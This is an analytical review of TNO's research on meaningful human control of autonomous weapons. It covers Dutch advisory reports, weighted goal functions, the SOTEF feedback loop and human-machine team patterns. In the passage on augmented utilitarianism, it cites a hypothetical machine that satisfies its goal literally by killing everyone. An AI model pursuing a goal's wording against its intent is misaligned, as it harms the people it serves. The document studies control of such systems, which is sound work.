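# TNO's defence research on meaningful human control of autonomous weapons

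## The Dutch policy question and TNO's part in it

TNO, the Netherlands Organisation for Applied Scientific Research, is a research institute that the Dutch state founded by law in 1932 to put science to practical use. Since about 2018, some of its defence researchers have worked on meaningful human control of autonomous weapons. An autonomous weapon usually means one that, once people have activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Meaningful human control is the requirement that people stay in control of decisions such as the use of force and remain answerable for them. Diplomats, lawyers and campaigners have used the phrase since 2013 without agreeing on what it demands. The TNO researchers took on the narrower task of turning it into something that engineers can design for and test. Their two main proposals are to fix values in advance, in a mathematical function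 that scores the outcomes of a machine's actions, and to divide morally difficult decisions among the people and machines of a team.

### TNO and the Ministry of Defence

TNO does this work largely for the Dutch Ministry of Defence. The researchers who wrote its 2019 article on the subject worked in the Ministry's research programmes, and TNO researchers called the Ministry "our customer" in a 2023 book chapter. *Autonomous abilities*, an outline of TNO's current programme, describes how the organisation advises the Ministry and industrial partners on intelligent systems, helps to specify them and tests them. The reasons it gives are mostly operational. A system that malfunctions or misbehaves hinders the operation it was meant to help, so commanders need it to be reliable and controllable, and TNO wants to bring new capabilities "from concept to frontline as quickly as possible". The Ministry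 therefore has its own interest in control, and it also wants to field the systems. Accordingly, the research starts from how to control them and leaves the question of whether to build them to others.

In April 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, called on states to suspend work on lethal autonomous robots until they had agreed on a framework. In November the Dutch government told parliament that its armed forces were not developing fully autonomous weapons and had no plans to do so. Yet the navy's Goalkeeper gun and the Patriot missile system could already select and engage targets on their own under an operator's supervision. In April 2015 the ministers of foreign affairs and defence requested advice on autonomous weapons from the Advisory Council on International Affairs (AIV) and a second standing body, the Advisory Committee on Issues of Public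 International Law (CAVV). The ministers asked, among other things, whether such weapons would change who is accountable and how useful the idea of meaningful human control might be. The two bodies' joint report, *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2015), appeared that October.

### The terms of the debate

The phrase "meaningful human control" came from Article 36, a British campaigning organisation named after the treaty article that obliges states to check whether a new weapon is lawful. The organisation began promoting the phrase in 2013. States first discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty, in May 2014. The Dutch ministers thought a consensus was emerging there on using the phrase, but noted that opinions on its meaning differed widely.

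An older terminology classifies weapons by the human's place in the "loop", the cycle of decisions that ends in an attack. With a human in the loop, a person chooses the target and the weapon does the rest, as with a Tomahawk cruise missile. With a human on the loop, the weapon finds its own targets while a person watches and can step in. The Goalkeeper and the Patriot work this way, though the AIV and CAVV conceded that the operator may have too little time to prevent a wrong engagement and may only be able to switch the system off afterwards. With a human out of the loop, nobody can halt the attack after activation. The Israeli Harpy, for example, flies a search pattern over a set area and attacks enemy radar installations that meet its programmed criteria. Its operators know what type of target it will hit but not which specific installation.

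International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, requires judgements that are hard to hand to such a machine. The principle of distinction obliges an attacker to aim only at military targets, not at civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack on a military target if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Attackers must also take precautions, such as calling off an attack if the target turns out not to be legitimate. In 2015 the Advisory Council on International Affairs and the CAVV expected that no weapon in the foreseeable future would be able to tell a civilian taking part in the fighting from one firing a gun in the air at a wedding. They also expected it to take at least ten years before a machine could weigh military advantage against civilian harm in most situations. Those ten years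 have now passed, but they also argued that a judgement of military advantage is partly subjective and depends on circumstances that can change within minutes.

If a machine whose behaviour nobody could foresee kills the wrong people, perhaps no one is fairly responsible for the deaths. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. Andreas Matthias described it in 2004 for machines that learn, and Robert Sparrow applied the idea to weapons in 2007. The problem of many hands is older and can arise even with a predictable machine. So many designers, buyers, programmers and officers contribute to an outcome that none of them did enough to answer for all of it.

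Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, published an account of meaningful human control in 2018 that addresses both problems. They set two conditions. *Tracking* requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. If a commander would hold fire because an ambulance has driven up, the weapon must hold fire too. *Tracing* requires that any outcome can be followed back to at least one person in the chain of design and use who understands what the system can do and recognises their own moral responsibility for it. Neither condition requires a person to fire each shot. A weapon might satisfy tracking with no operator watching, and an operator who approves every shot without understanding the machine would not satisfy tracing. But the conditions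 give engineers no way to decide whose reasons count when people in the chain disagree, or to check that a machine follows those reasons.

### The report of 2015

The AIV and CAVV began by defining an autonomous weapon as one that "selects and engages targets" without human intervention. These are the critical functions, so an aircraft that only refuels or lands by itself does not qualify. The targets are ones "matching certain predefined criteria", which means that people have specified the type of target beforehand. The weapon acts "following a human decision to deploy" it, so every attack begins with a decision by a person, who knows that the attack, "once launched, cannot be stopped by human intervention".

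The last clause confines the term to weapons with the human out of the loop, which excludes the Goalkeeper and the Patriot. The AIV and CAVV believed that their definition reflected those in use elsewhere, including that of the US Department of Defense. However, the American directive of 2012 also covers weapons that an operator can override, so the Dutch definition is narrower. The two bodies used a separate term, the *fully* autonomous weapon, for a machine that learns its own rules and attacks targets nobody has programmed. They thought such a weapon was unlikely to appear for decades and could not see why a state would want one.

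What, then, is meaningful control? A soldier who presses a button when it lights up, with no other information, does not have it. On the other hand, the AIV and CAVV rejected the demand of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a campaigning group, that a commander should have full awareness of the target area and a means of aborting the attack. Soldiers have been shooting without perfect awareness since the catapult. From a working paper by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre the two bodies took over three components:

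- People make informed, conscious decisions about the use of the weapon.
- They know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the attack is lawful.
- Designers have tested the weapon under realistic conditions, and the people who use it have had proper training.

All three apply to any weapon, as the Advisory Council on International Affairs admitted. The report also borrowed a list from Article 36 that is more specific to autonomy. Control shrinks as the weapon operates for longer, over a wider area, with a broader description of its targets, and among more people and objects that fit the description. A weapon that looks for vehicles by their heat and shape, for example, may pick out a school bus. These factors are matters of degree, and some are measurable, so the list is probably the part of the report most useful to an engineer.

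The main dispute was over where in the use of a weapon humans must have control. Article 36 wanted control over each individual attack. The AIV and CAVV looked at the whole targeting process, which they called the wider loop. In NATO practice this process has six steps: setting the objectives, developing and ranking targets, analysing the available means, the commander's decision, planning and carrying out the mission, and assessing the result. On this reading even a Harpy can be under meaningful human control, because someone chose the area, the period and the type of target. The report also requires that a commander be able to foresee what the weapon might do, though not exactly what it will do. Once people can no longer predict its behaviour, meaningful human control ends. This requirement is the report's answer to the possible objection that the test is too easy to pass, since no weapon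 yet deploys itself.

The AIV and CAVV applied the same reasoning to accountability. They argued that it would shift from the soldier who picks a target to the commander who decides to deploy the weapon and the person who activates it, rather than disappear, as Human Rights Watch had argued. A commander who sends a weapon into a setting it was not designed for accepts a substantial risk of war crimes, and Dutch criminal law can punish that as recklessness. The International Criminal Court may be unable to do so, because according to prevailing scholarly opinion its statute excludes this sort of recklessness. In that case, the two bodies wrote, there would be a gap in accountability, which makes the report less reassuring on this point than its summary. They also accepted that a commander cannot be liable for a weapon in the way he is liable for subordinates, since he can hardly fail in a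 duty to punish a machine.

The AIV and CAVV called a moratorium "inexpedient and unfeasible" and saw no need for new law. Only five states had spoken in favour of a moratorium or a ban that April. The two bodies wanted the government to use meaningful human control as a benchmark when reviewing new weapons, and to insist on "morally responsible engineering" at the design stage. They also suggested that the government revisit the report in five years.

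### What the second report kept and changed

The government did so with a new request in June 2020, a few months before the five years were up. The Advisory Council on International Affairs responded with *Autonomous weapon systems* (2022; Dutch text 2021), again written jointly with the CAVV. The two bodies kept the 2015 definition and meaningful human control as the central principle. But they now urged the Netherlands to pursue an explicit ban on fully autonomous weapons, in a new protocol to the UN convention, together with further regulation of what they called semi-autonomous weapons. They also wanted the country to invest in semi-autonomous weapons. They dropped the loop labels, which had "not proved helpful" in the international talks, and adopted a scale of five levels of autonomy. At the first level a person selects the target and starts the attack, and at the fifth the weapon does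 both, based on goals that people set when they planned the mission or activated the weapon.

The new categories fit the old definition badly. In 2015 the Harpy was the leading example of an autonomous weapon. The second report lists it as semi-autonomous, a class that the AIV and CAVV took from the ethics committee of the French Ministry of Defence. Yet the Harpy, which searches for a programmed type of target and cannot be recalled, still meets the definition of an autonomous weapon that they kept. It also appears to belong on the fifth level of their scale, full autonomy, where they see no meaningful human control and therefore no lawful use. This leaves designers without a clear way to tell whether a system would fall under the proposed ban.

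The second report is more concrete about control itself. The Advisory Council on International Affairs and the CAVV divided control across development, procurement and deployment, and reasoned that the more autonomous the weapon, the earlier in this chain people must exercise control. They proposed limits on the type of target, the duration, the area and the presence of civilians. They also warned of automation bias, the tendency of operators to trust the system's output too readily.

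They softened their position on accountability, writing that it is "quite possible" that nobody is legally liable for a harmful outcome, because each person performed their own part properly. This is the problem of many hands, and the 2015 claim that accountability shifts without leaving a gap does not resolve it. They suggested considering strict liability for the state, which would make it answer for the damage even if it had done nothing wrong. That would secure compensation for victims but would not identify a person who had been in control.

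The government's position moved in a similar direction. The Netherlands used the 2015 definition in a 2017 working paper for the UN talks. In June 2021, responding to a proposal by the member of parliament Salima Belhaj for a ban, the government acknowledged that states had no consensus on meaningful human control. In July 2022 it joined six other European states in proposing to outlaw weapons that operate completely outside human control and to regulate the rest, which is close to what the second report advised.

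### TNO's place in the two reports

The committee consulted TNO researchers as experts for both reports. The four experts in 2015 included Leon Kester, a senior research scientist at TNO, and van den Hoven of Delft. The published list for the second report names eighteen experts, three of them from TNO: Jurriaan van Diggelen, Pieter Elands and Rogier Verberk. Elands and Kester also wrote a memorandum for the committee's meeting with military experts in February 2021. The 2021 report includes a diagram from the memorandum, showing a fully autonomous system that observes its surroundings, works out the possible actions and uses a "goal function" to find the most valuable one. TNO's researchers see the goal function as an instrument of human control, but the report uses it only to explain how an autonomous system works. The AIV and CAVV also cited TNO's 2019 article in a passage on the duties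 of developers, suppliers and commanders over the life of a system.

TNO's publications refer little to the advisory reports. The notes of the 2019 article do not mention the 2015 report, although Kester had advised on the report and co-wrote the article. TNO's 2023 and 2024 papers do cite the 2021 report, but for the point that no agreed definition of meaningful human control exists. The 2021 report also recommends attention to "machine ethics", where people program the permissible decisions beforehand, and to "transfer of control", where a machine receives a decision only under certain conditions. These ideas resemble TNO's own two answers, but the AIV and CAVV cite no TNO work for either. The record shows that people who knew each other's work exchanged expertise, but not that the advisory bodies commissioned TNO's research or that the research grew out of their reports.

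TNO's main publications on the subject, with the memorandum, are these:

- 2018: a conference paper by Peter Werkhoven, Kester and Mark Neerincx on giving autonomous systems their goals.
- 2019: "Governing Ethical and Effective Behaviour of Intelligent Systems", by Elands, Kester and three colleagues, in the journal *Militaire Spectator*.
- February 2021: the memorandum by Elands and Kester for the advisory committee.
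- February 2023: a position paper for an international summit on military AI in The Hague. TNO's *First global summit on AI in the military domain* (2023) presents its proposal, a "socio-technological feedback loop" that involves all stakeholders in the governance, design, development and use of a system.
- 2023 and 2024: papers by van Diggelen and others on human control in military human-machine teams.

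Diplomats have not settled the question in the meantime. The UN convention's 128 member states met in Geneva in November 2026, where Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). The states agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" of uncertain legal status. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) describes this as a failure to agree on a mandate for binding rules. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the talks will continue until 2028.

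## Values fixed in advance: the goal function and the feedback loop

TNO's first answer is to make the hard decisions before the mission. In a 2019 article in *Militaire Spectator*, Elands, Huizing and colleagues proposed giving a machine a goal function that combines several weighted goals into a single score. In their example, travel time, comfort, environmental impact and road safety each have a weight, and a self-driving car picks the route and driving style with the best total score. A military system would do the same with ethical, legal and military goals. It should then make the decisions that qualified people would make if they had enough time and information.

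The more obvious method is to program the machine with rules, such as the rules of engagement that set out when a force may shoot. Rules are easy to read, and it is usually clear when a machine has broken one. But nobody can write a rule for every situation, and rules sometimes conflict. The goal function is meant to weigh conflicting rules against each other.

### Who sets what

Elands and colleagues divide the work among the branches of the state, the armed forces and industry:

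1. The legislature sets the ethical and legal goals, including the laws of war. These apply to missions of every kind, and campaign groups, allies and courts can inspect them.
2. When the government approves a mission, it sets the strategic goals and, with the military authorities, the rules of engagement.
3. The commander turns these into a mission goal function, which must comply with everything set above it.
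4. The manufacturer tests the system against the ethical goals and a range of missions before anyone deploys it.
5. The courts decide afterwards who is accountable for any unlawful act.

The machine may not change its goal function. It estimates the current state of the world, predicts the outcome of each possible action, and selects the course of action that scores best. Before the mission, the commander can ask how the function would apply in hypothetical cases. The commander then sees an explanation of the selected plan and approves or vetoes it. Once the plan is running, the commander or an operator can abort it if the system performs well below expectations or departs from its function, for instance because a component has failed. Anyone who intervenes against a plan that follows from the function must answer for doing so, possibly before a court.

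TNO's *Handhaving van de regels en fysieke verdediging* (2019), a position paper for a parliamentary round table on drones and "killer robots" that January, outlines the same scheme. In it, TNO claimed that the system would always make the right choices, as a human would, even when values conflict. TNO conceded that large technical challenges remained but said they did not affect the principle. The journal article is more cautious, noting that its claims still need validation through research.

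### From weights to a decision

The 2019 article describes the calculation only in words. For cars, Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues (2025), in *A methodology for ethical decision-making in automated vehicles*, give the simplest form of such a function as a weighted sum:

U(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x)

Here x is one way events could turn out, each u measures how well x serves one goal, and each w is the weight of that goal. An action can turn out in several ways, so the system also needs a method for combining their scores. Elands and colleagues mention two. In symbols, their prose comes to this:

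- *Expected utility:* choose the action a with the highest value of Σ P(x | a) · U(x), the average score weighted by probability.
- *Worst case:* choose the action a whose lowest possible U(x) is highest.

A scenario in *Operationalization of meaningful human control for military AI* (Elands, Heijnen and Werkhoven, 2023) shows how much the method matters. Refugees are walking towards a UN military compound when dozens of small drones carrying grenades attack it. The commander uses live video from her own drone to shoot down only the attacking drones that are not above the refugees. Then the video fails. She can keep firing without it, cease fire, or switch the counter-drone system to fully automatic. The system still receives data from her drone and will not attack drones flying above people, but it is less accurate than a skilled operator.

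The paper attaches no numbers to these options. The ones below are invented, and they count every casualty equally.

| Option | Expected casualties | Casualties in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Keep firing blind | 3 | 10 |
| Cease fire | 3 | 5 |
| Switch to automatic | 1.5 | 8 |

The automatic mode scores better on average, but ceasing fire scores better in the worst case. Both calculations use the same predictions and weights, so choosing between them is a moral choice about how much risk of disaster to accept for a better average. Elands and colleagues don't assign that choice to anyone. They give the "what" of the goal function to the legislature and the commander, and the "how" of problem-solving to the engineers. A method for combining scores looks like part of the "how", which would leave the choice to programmers, yet they object to present-day systems partly because programmers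 set the objectives.

The weights can also reverse the result. Suppose all the casualties would be refugees in the automatic mode and soldiers under a ceasefire order. If a refugee counts three times as much as a soldier, the automatic mode scores 4.5 and ceasing fire still scores 3, so ceasing fire now has the better average too. In the paper, the commander chooses the automatic mode, partly because the first refugees will soon reach the compound and would have no immediate shelter from the drones.

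Elands, Heijnen and Werkhoven present the scenario as an example of control exercised beforehand, with advanced moral and world models built into the machine. But the commander makes the decisive choice while under fire.

### The case for control in advance

The reasoning behind the framework can be set out in four steps:

1. Legislators, rather than soldiers or programmers, should decide which values govern the use of force.
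2. They can write those values as weights in a function.
3. The system can predict the effects of its actions well enough to apply the function.
4. The system therefore does what the legislators decided, and people remain in control even when nobody acts in the moment.

The easiest step to accept is that legislators should set the values. Officers now interpret general rules under time pressure, and software already estimates collateral damage according to what its designers thought relevant. A published goal function would at least make such choices public. However, if no ethical goal function exists when a mission begins, Elands and colleagues allow the commander to write the ethical part under time pressure and the legislature to evaluate it later. Every mission would fall under this exception until a parliament had agreed on a set of weights. Publishing the function could also help an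 enemy, who can exploit knowing what the machine will refuse to do.

The weights are more contentious. *Expected Utilitarianism* (2020) argues that maximising a function commits a system to a form of utilitarianism, the doctrine that the right act is the one with the best total consequences, and so to its known faults. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) lists two objections that apply to weapons. The first is that assigning a number to a human life implies a price in money, and the second is that a function forces a ranking of situations that nobody can really compare. There is also a legal problem, because in a plain weighted sum enough military value can outweigh any harm, including that of a deliberate attack on civilians, which the principle of distinction always forbids.

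Kester has a partial reply in *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety* (Aliman and Kester, 2019), which begins with machines that satisfy the wording of a goal in a way nobody wanted. A machine with the goal of making all people happy might kill everyone, because then no unhappy person is left. Aliman and Kester attribute this to goal functions that score only the final state and ignore how people today feel about the way it came about. Augmented utilitarianism instead scores the whole transition, from the starting state through the action to the outcome, as the people judging it experience it. The 2019 framework adopts this idea, so two operations with the same number of deaths can score differently if soldiers in one of them used refugees as cover.

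This answers the complaint that only outcomes count, but the machine still maximises its goal function. Aliman and Kester also describe their theory as non-normative, meaning that it derives what a society should want a machine to do from goals the society has chosen. A society that cared little about foreign civilians would get a goal function that gave them little weight, and nothing in the theory would correct it.

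Hard-coded limits are the better reply. Elands and colleagues suggest programming some rules, such as the rules of engagement, as a "red line" that no score can outweigh. They accept that the system may then miss the best-scoring action, but expect people to trust and understand it more. A few absolute prohibitions would not bring back the problem of writing a rule for every situation, but they would not remove the need for numbers either. The counter-drone system can only estimate whether people are standing below its target. A rule that forbids any risk to them may stop the system from ever firing, and a rule that allows some risk, such as one per cent, requires someone to choose that figure.

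TNO's own admissions weaken its case most on prediction. Elands and colleagues wrote in 2023 that world models and moral models are "by definition approximations of reality", and that checking that a system interprets its observations correctly "can be challenging". They want the operator to take over if the models do not cover a situation, but that requires someone to notice that the models have failed. In the scenario, the commander has just lost track of the refugees, so she would take over when she knows least. The same paper recommends control in advance for saturation attacks, in which more weapons arrive at once than people can respond to. Nobody could take over in time during such an attack, even though that is when this fallback is most needed.

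Even with good weights and good predictions, the last step of the argument does not quite follow. Elands and colleagues criticise current operations for the problem of many hands, and their framework gives each participant a defined task, which makes an error in any one task easier to trace. But a bad result can also occur when the weights looked reasonable, the mission complied with them and the machine passed its tests. A court would then find that everyone had done their task correctly, which is the situation the second AIV/CAVV report warned of.

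### Does the override rule discourage intervention?

These weaknesses make the right to veto and abort more important, but the rule on overriding may undermine it. Elands and colleagues write that a person who intervenes against the machine's plan "will be held accountable for disregarding the boundary conditions" set from above. This assumes that the machine has applied those conditions correctly. In milder wording for parliament, TNO says that a person can still intervene as long as they account for it.

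A commander might think there is a one-in-three chance that the system has mistaken refugees for fighters. If she stops it and is wrong, she has to justify herself, whereas letting it continue follows a plan derived from the legislature's goal function. The framework lets her abort when the system malfunctions, but at that moment she cannot tell a malfunction from a correct decision that she dislikes. Automation bias would also push her to let it continue.

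One defence of the rule is that commanders already answer for their decisions, and that an officer free to override the machine could set aside limits that a parliament had imposed. The courts could also examine a decision to let the machine continue, since they judge all unlawful acts. But the article describes the burden of justification only for the person who intervenes. It also lists relief from moral pressure as an advantage of the framework, because such pressure may make commanders over-cautious. Requiring the same justification for approving a plan as for stopping it would remove the imbalance, but commanders would lose some of that relief.

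### What the choice experiments found

In 2019 Elands and colleagues announced "choice model experiments" for the coming year. In these experiments, people choose between outcomes, and researchers infer from their choices how much weight they give each feature. TNO does not appear to have published one on weapons. It supported one that appeared in December 2025, but that experiment concerns cars.

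Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025), in *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions*, recruited 89 people on a university campus, mostly students. Each made 24 choices about what an automated car should do in a dilemma. The options differed in physical and psychological harm, the victim's age and responsibility for the danger, the legality of the car's action, and environmental damage. Weights fitted to these choices predicted 63.8% of them, against 50% for guessing. Agreement between participants was low, at 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Researchers usually want at least 0.67 for even tentative conclusions. Gros and colleagues attribute the low agreement to real differences in values, which is plausible because the participants passed attention checks. If so, the average weights may describe few of the participants.

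The weights also fit poorly with what participants said. All of them thought physical harm should always count, and 21% thought legality never should. Yet in the life-threatening scenarios, the first set of weights gives 1.87 points to the step from lawful driving to a severe violation, but only about 1.15 to the step from severe injury to death. This may be a statistical artefact, since many of the estimates were hard to separate and Gros and colleagues later dropped or merged several of them. A legislature would still need to notice such a trade-off before adopting the weights.

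Their final goal function first picks the option in the lower class of physical harm, and uses the weights only if both options fall in the same class. This rule is effectively a hard-coded limit. The researchers took it from a pilot study and did not test it in the main experiment, where participants never had to choose between the two classes.

Two related studies suggest that the weights people give to moral features are less stable than a fixed goal function requires. In the methodology paper, 100 participants rated the relevance of moral features, and four ratings, including those for physical harm and legality, changed between life-threatening and ordinary situations. In *Moral Attribute Elicitation for Automated Vehicles*, Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025) showed people traffic scenes as drawings or as 3D animations. Those who saw the animations gave more importance to physical damage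 and vulnerability, and less to preserving the car. This result does not show which format gives the truer answer, so it does not confirm Aliman and Kester's earlier proposal that virtual reality could reduce bias in people's judgements.

Asking the public about weapons is feasible. *Autonomous military systems beyond human control*, a study from outside TNO, consulted 1,980 Australians about an autonomous minesweeping submarine and a drone that can drop bombs. Participants chose design features within a limited budget, so they had to trade one value against another. Their choices show which safeguards people want, but not how a machine should weigh one death against another.

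### The feedback loop

TNO's answer to unstable values and imperfect models is to keep revising them. The position paper of 2023 introduced the method for military use, and Heijnen, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues, in *A Socio-Technical Feedback Loop for Responsible Military AI Life-Cycles*, gave a fuller version in 2024 under the name SOTEF loop. It consists of four linked cycles:

- *Governance* produces the laws, policies and principles, and runs over the longest period.
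- *Design* divides tasks and responsibilities between people and machines, and turns values into requirements.
- *Development* builds and tests the system and trains its users. Developers should not make moral choices of their own here.
- *Operation* covers the decision to use the system, its configuration for a mission, its actual use and the review afterwards.

Each larger cycle sets limits for the smaller ones, and experience from the smaller ones leads to changes in the larger.

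In the 2023 version, a team of stakeholders takes on many of the tasks that the 2019 framework gave to the legislature alone. The team includes legislators, lawyers, ethicists, soldiers, engineers and campaign groups, all with a mandate to decide. For a particular system in a particular setting, it assesses the risk of unintentional harm, defines the goals and values, and decides whether the machine needs a "harm model", an approximate representation of those values. After testing, it judges whether the system is fit for use. Simple rules may be enough for a predictable system in a bounded setting. Elands and colleagues reserve the mathematical function for complex, time-critical situations where not using the machine could also lead to deaths.

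By 2024 the ethical goal function had become one of fifteen methods and functions in a table. Others are much simpler. Legislators can prohibit the use of a system in cities, planners can limit the area where it operates, and an operator can take over remotely when something unexpected happens. This is a considerable retreat from the 2019 position, and a sensible one, because a limit on the area works even if the goal function's weights are wrong.

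Heijnen and colleagues illustrate the loop with the example of a base in a city where suicide bombers have been driving cars full of explosives at the gate. The guards have very little time to react, so the commander installs RivalReveal, a set of rapid-fire guns that can stop a light vehicle. A guard can order them in advance to fire automatically within a marked zone. The guard may misidentify a car, and because space is short, the base's own personnel cannot always stay out of the zone. The SOTEF loop starts with a legal review of the weapon, which leads to requirements for the operator's display and for automatic responses to failures. Users then receive training. After deployment, the people responsible monitor incidents and use them to improve the training, the design and, if necessary, the ethical guidelines.

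The example shows where people could exercise control, but it leaves out the hard decisions. It doesn't specify how much risk to bystanders is acceptable or how many incidents would take the guns out of service. If the feedback loop relies on incidents at the gate, corrections come after people have died. Simulation can reduce the number of deaths only as far as its model of the street is accurate.

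Heijnen and colleagues also acknowledge that stakeholders may lack time and money, or fear losing their independence by taking part. The method relies on openness and willingness to cooperate, which the researchers admit are rare in practice. People also find it hard to put their values into words, because they often judge right and wrong by emotion, and their judgements vary with their role. The chapter suggests scenarios and virtual reality as aids, and expresses the hope of involving citizens of the area where a mission takes place, which would help protect people whom a society's own weights might neglect. The 2023 paper adds that no institution yet exists to judge whether a team represents everyone it should.

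In 2024 Heijnen and colleagues wrote that they were applying the method to realistic use cases, but no completed military case appears to have followed. Mondai's *Designing and Developing Ethically Aligned Defence AI*, the programme of a conference at a Delft AI centre, lists a TNO talk on a "value-based risk governance dashboard" for defence, which may be a step towards such a case. TNO's *Developing moral models for AI systems* presents a research programme for defence and other fields, but its worked example is again a car, which pulls over illegally to let an ambulance pass. TNO's public page about defence, *Meaningful human control in defence applications*, does not mention goal functions and recommends teams in which people and AI systems work as partners.

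## Moral decisions divided between people and machines

TNO's second answer is to leave moral judgement to people and the rest of the work to machines. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest account of this approach. Under its definition, people have meaningful control if they are able to make all the moral decisions and machines make none. A machine may still carry out a moral decision that a person has made.

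To be able to decide, a person needs enough time, information and awareness of the situation. A car that returns control to its driver just before a collision does not meet this condition. The driver can do nothing, yet will probably be blamed for the designers' mistake. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this position a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the impact.

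### What counts as a moral decision

The condition on machines is harder to apply, because van Diggelen and colleagues count any decision that affects human values as moral. Those values include life, safety, privacy, freedom, equality and comradeship. A decision counts even if its effect comes much later in the chain of command, and so does a choice to do nothing or to pass the decision on. Taken literally, this definition leaves almost no tasks for a military machine. They give moving around as a task that a machine can safely have, but in another of their examples, the height at which a surveillance drone flies is a moral matter because low flight invades people's privacy. Sorting contacts into friendly and hostile also raises moral issues, since someone may open fire because of the result.

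Three naval cases in the chapter point to a narrower reading:

- A *guided torpedo* carries out a decision that people made when they launched it.
- An *intelligent mine* explodes when it recognises the acoustic signature of a ship. People chose the signature, but they don't know the circumstances in which a ship will match it.
- An *unmanned vessel* neutralises any contact that it classifies as a threat. Here the machine judges what a threat is.

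Van Diggelen and colleagues place these cases on a spectrum and concede that the boundary "is not clearly definable". An expert has to judge whether the machine has any freedom in interpreting its orders. This is a better test than whether the machine's behaviour affects human values. It allows a drone to change height under a fixed rule, and it counts against the vessel. The test is also stricter than the Delft philosophers' tracking condition, which a machine could meet by responding to moral reasons itself.

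Designers can work with a blurred boundary because they can make an order more precise until little is left to interpret, but a court or treaty body cannot work with one. Two experts could reasonably disagree about the mine, and a navy that wants it can choose the more favourable opinion. The definition forbids machines to make *any* moral decision, but freedom of interpretation comes in degrees, so someone has to choose a cut-off, and the chapter does not specify who.

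### Deciding in advance or in the moment

People can exercise control while a moral problem is unfolding (real-time control) or before it arises (prior control). An operator who takes over a drone remotely can know all the relevant facts, if the drone transmits them, but may have only seconds to weigh them. A planner who gives the drone instructions the week before has time to think but must guess the circumstances. Van Diggelen and colleagues recommend making as many moral decisions as possible in advance and using real-time control for last-minute adjustments.

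People are least able to combine an advance decision with last-minute adjustments where autonomy is most useful. According to the chapter, armed forces want autonomous machines because the radio link may fail, events may move too fast for an operator, or there may be too many machines to steer. Each of these conditions also makes last-minute adjustments difficult, so control then depends mainly on the advance decision.

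The chapter's team design patterns are reusable schemes for dividing work between people and machines. For example, if civilians appear while a drone is surveying an area at low altitude, someone must choose between inspecting the area thoroughly and protecting the civilians' privacy.

- *Human takeover:* an operator notices the civilians, takes over and decides how high the drone should fly.
- *Decision beforehand:* before the mission, a person forbids low flight over civilians, and the drone obeys. Variants involve several people in the decision or add a human check just before the act.
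- *Recognition only:* the drone detects that the situation is morally sensitive and leaves the decision to a person.
- *Artificial moral agent:* the drone uses a computational model of morality to choose the height itself.

Takeover requires an operator who is ready to step in at any time. The researchers call this role dull and time-consuming when they discuss ordinary supervision. Setting a rule beforehand relieves the operator of this role, but the rule fails if the drone does not recognise the civilians.

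Having the drone only recognise morally sensitive situations, and leave the decisions to people, looks like a compromise. Van Diggelen and colleagues describe it as a light form of moral agency. However, their own definition of a moral decision includes delegating a decision, and this drone decides when to delegate. If it misses a sensitive situation, no one learns that a decision was needed. The drone would be safer as an aid to a human observer than as a replacement for one.

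The artificial moral agent is the most disputed of the four. The chapter describes the technology as still at an early stage in 2023, and warns that a machine without grief, fear or regret may only simulate morality superficially.

### Five patterns of control

*Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence* (van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass, 2025) describes five patterns and the state of mind each requires of the people in control.

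| Pattern | What people do | What they need | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Real-time | One operator directs or supervises the machine | Situation awareness, including what is morally and legally at stake | Small reconnaissance drone |
| 2. Distributed real-time | Several people direct it together | Shared awareness: each knows a part, the group knows the whole | Reaper drone |
| 3. Prior | They give precise instructions, then have no contact | Anticipatory awareness: foresight of what the machine will meet | Harpy |
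| 4. Goal-based | They set a goal, and the machine chooses its actions | Anticipatory awareness and an understanding of the system | "Slaughterbot", which fails the test |
| 5. Teaming | People and machines coordinate as the task requires | Justified trust in the team | House search with robots |

The Reaper is an armed aircraft that a pilot and a sensor operator fly from the ground, often with a mission coordinator and an intelligence analyst. None of them needs to understand the whole situation as long as they communicate well. But the researchers acknowledge that sharing control also brings back the problem of many hands.

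Prior control depends on a correct prediction. In one of the paper's examples, someone sends a drone over a village by a route that avoids sacred buildings. If the drone meets an unforeseen funeral procession, the sender may have lost meaningful control. Anyone approving such a system beforehand can therefore assess only how likely the prediction is to be correct. The Harpy's designers made prediction easier by limiting its search to two hours, and they did not intend it for cities. Van Diggelen and colleagues therefore consider it controllable, a clearer verdict than the second AIV/CAVV report allows.

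The slaughterbot comes from a 2017 campaign film in which swarms of tiny drones use face recognition to kill political opponents. Its operator would have to know how it treats people who look alike, partly hidden faces, and targets surrounded by bystanders. The researchers think an operator is unlikely to know all this, and they judge the weapon insufficiently controllable and unethical.

Their verdict is convincing, but their distinction between the slaughterbot and the Harpy is less so. They write that the Harpy receives detailed instructions for action, while the slaughterbot receives only a goal. Yet both receive a description of a target and attack whatever they find that matches it. The more important difference is probably that an operator can better predict what will match a radar signature away from cities than who will match a face in a crowd.

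The five patterns are among 27 possible combinations of three design choices, each with three options. Designers choose what people control (an action, a goal or a joint activity), when they control it, and who controls it (one person, several people, or people and machines together). Lane assistance in a car is another of the 27, in which driver and machine jointly control an action in real time. The researchers picked the five to represent the main kinds of military system under debate.

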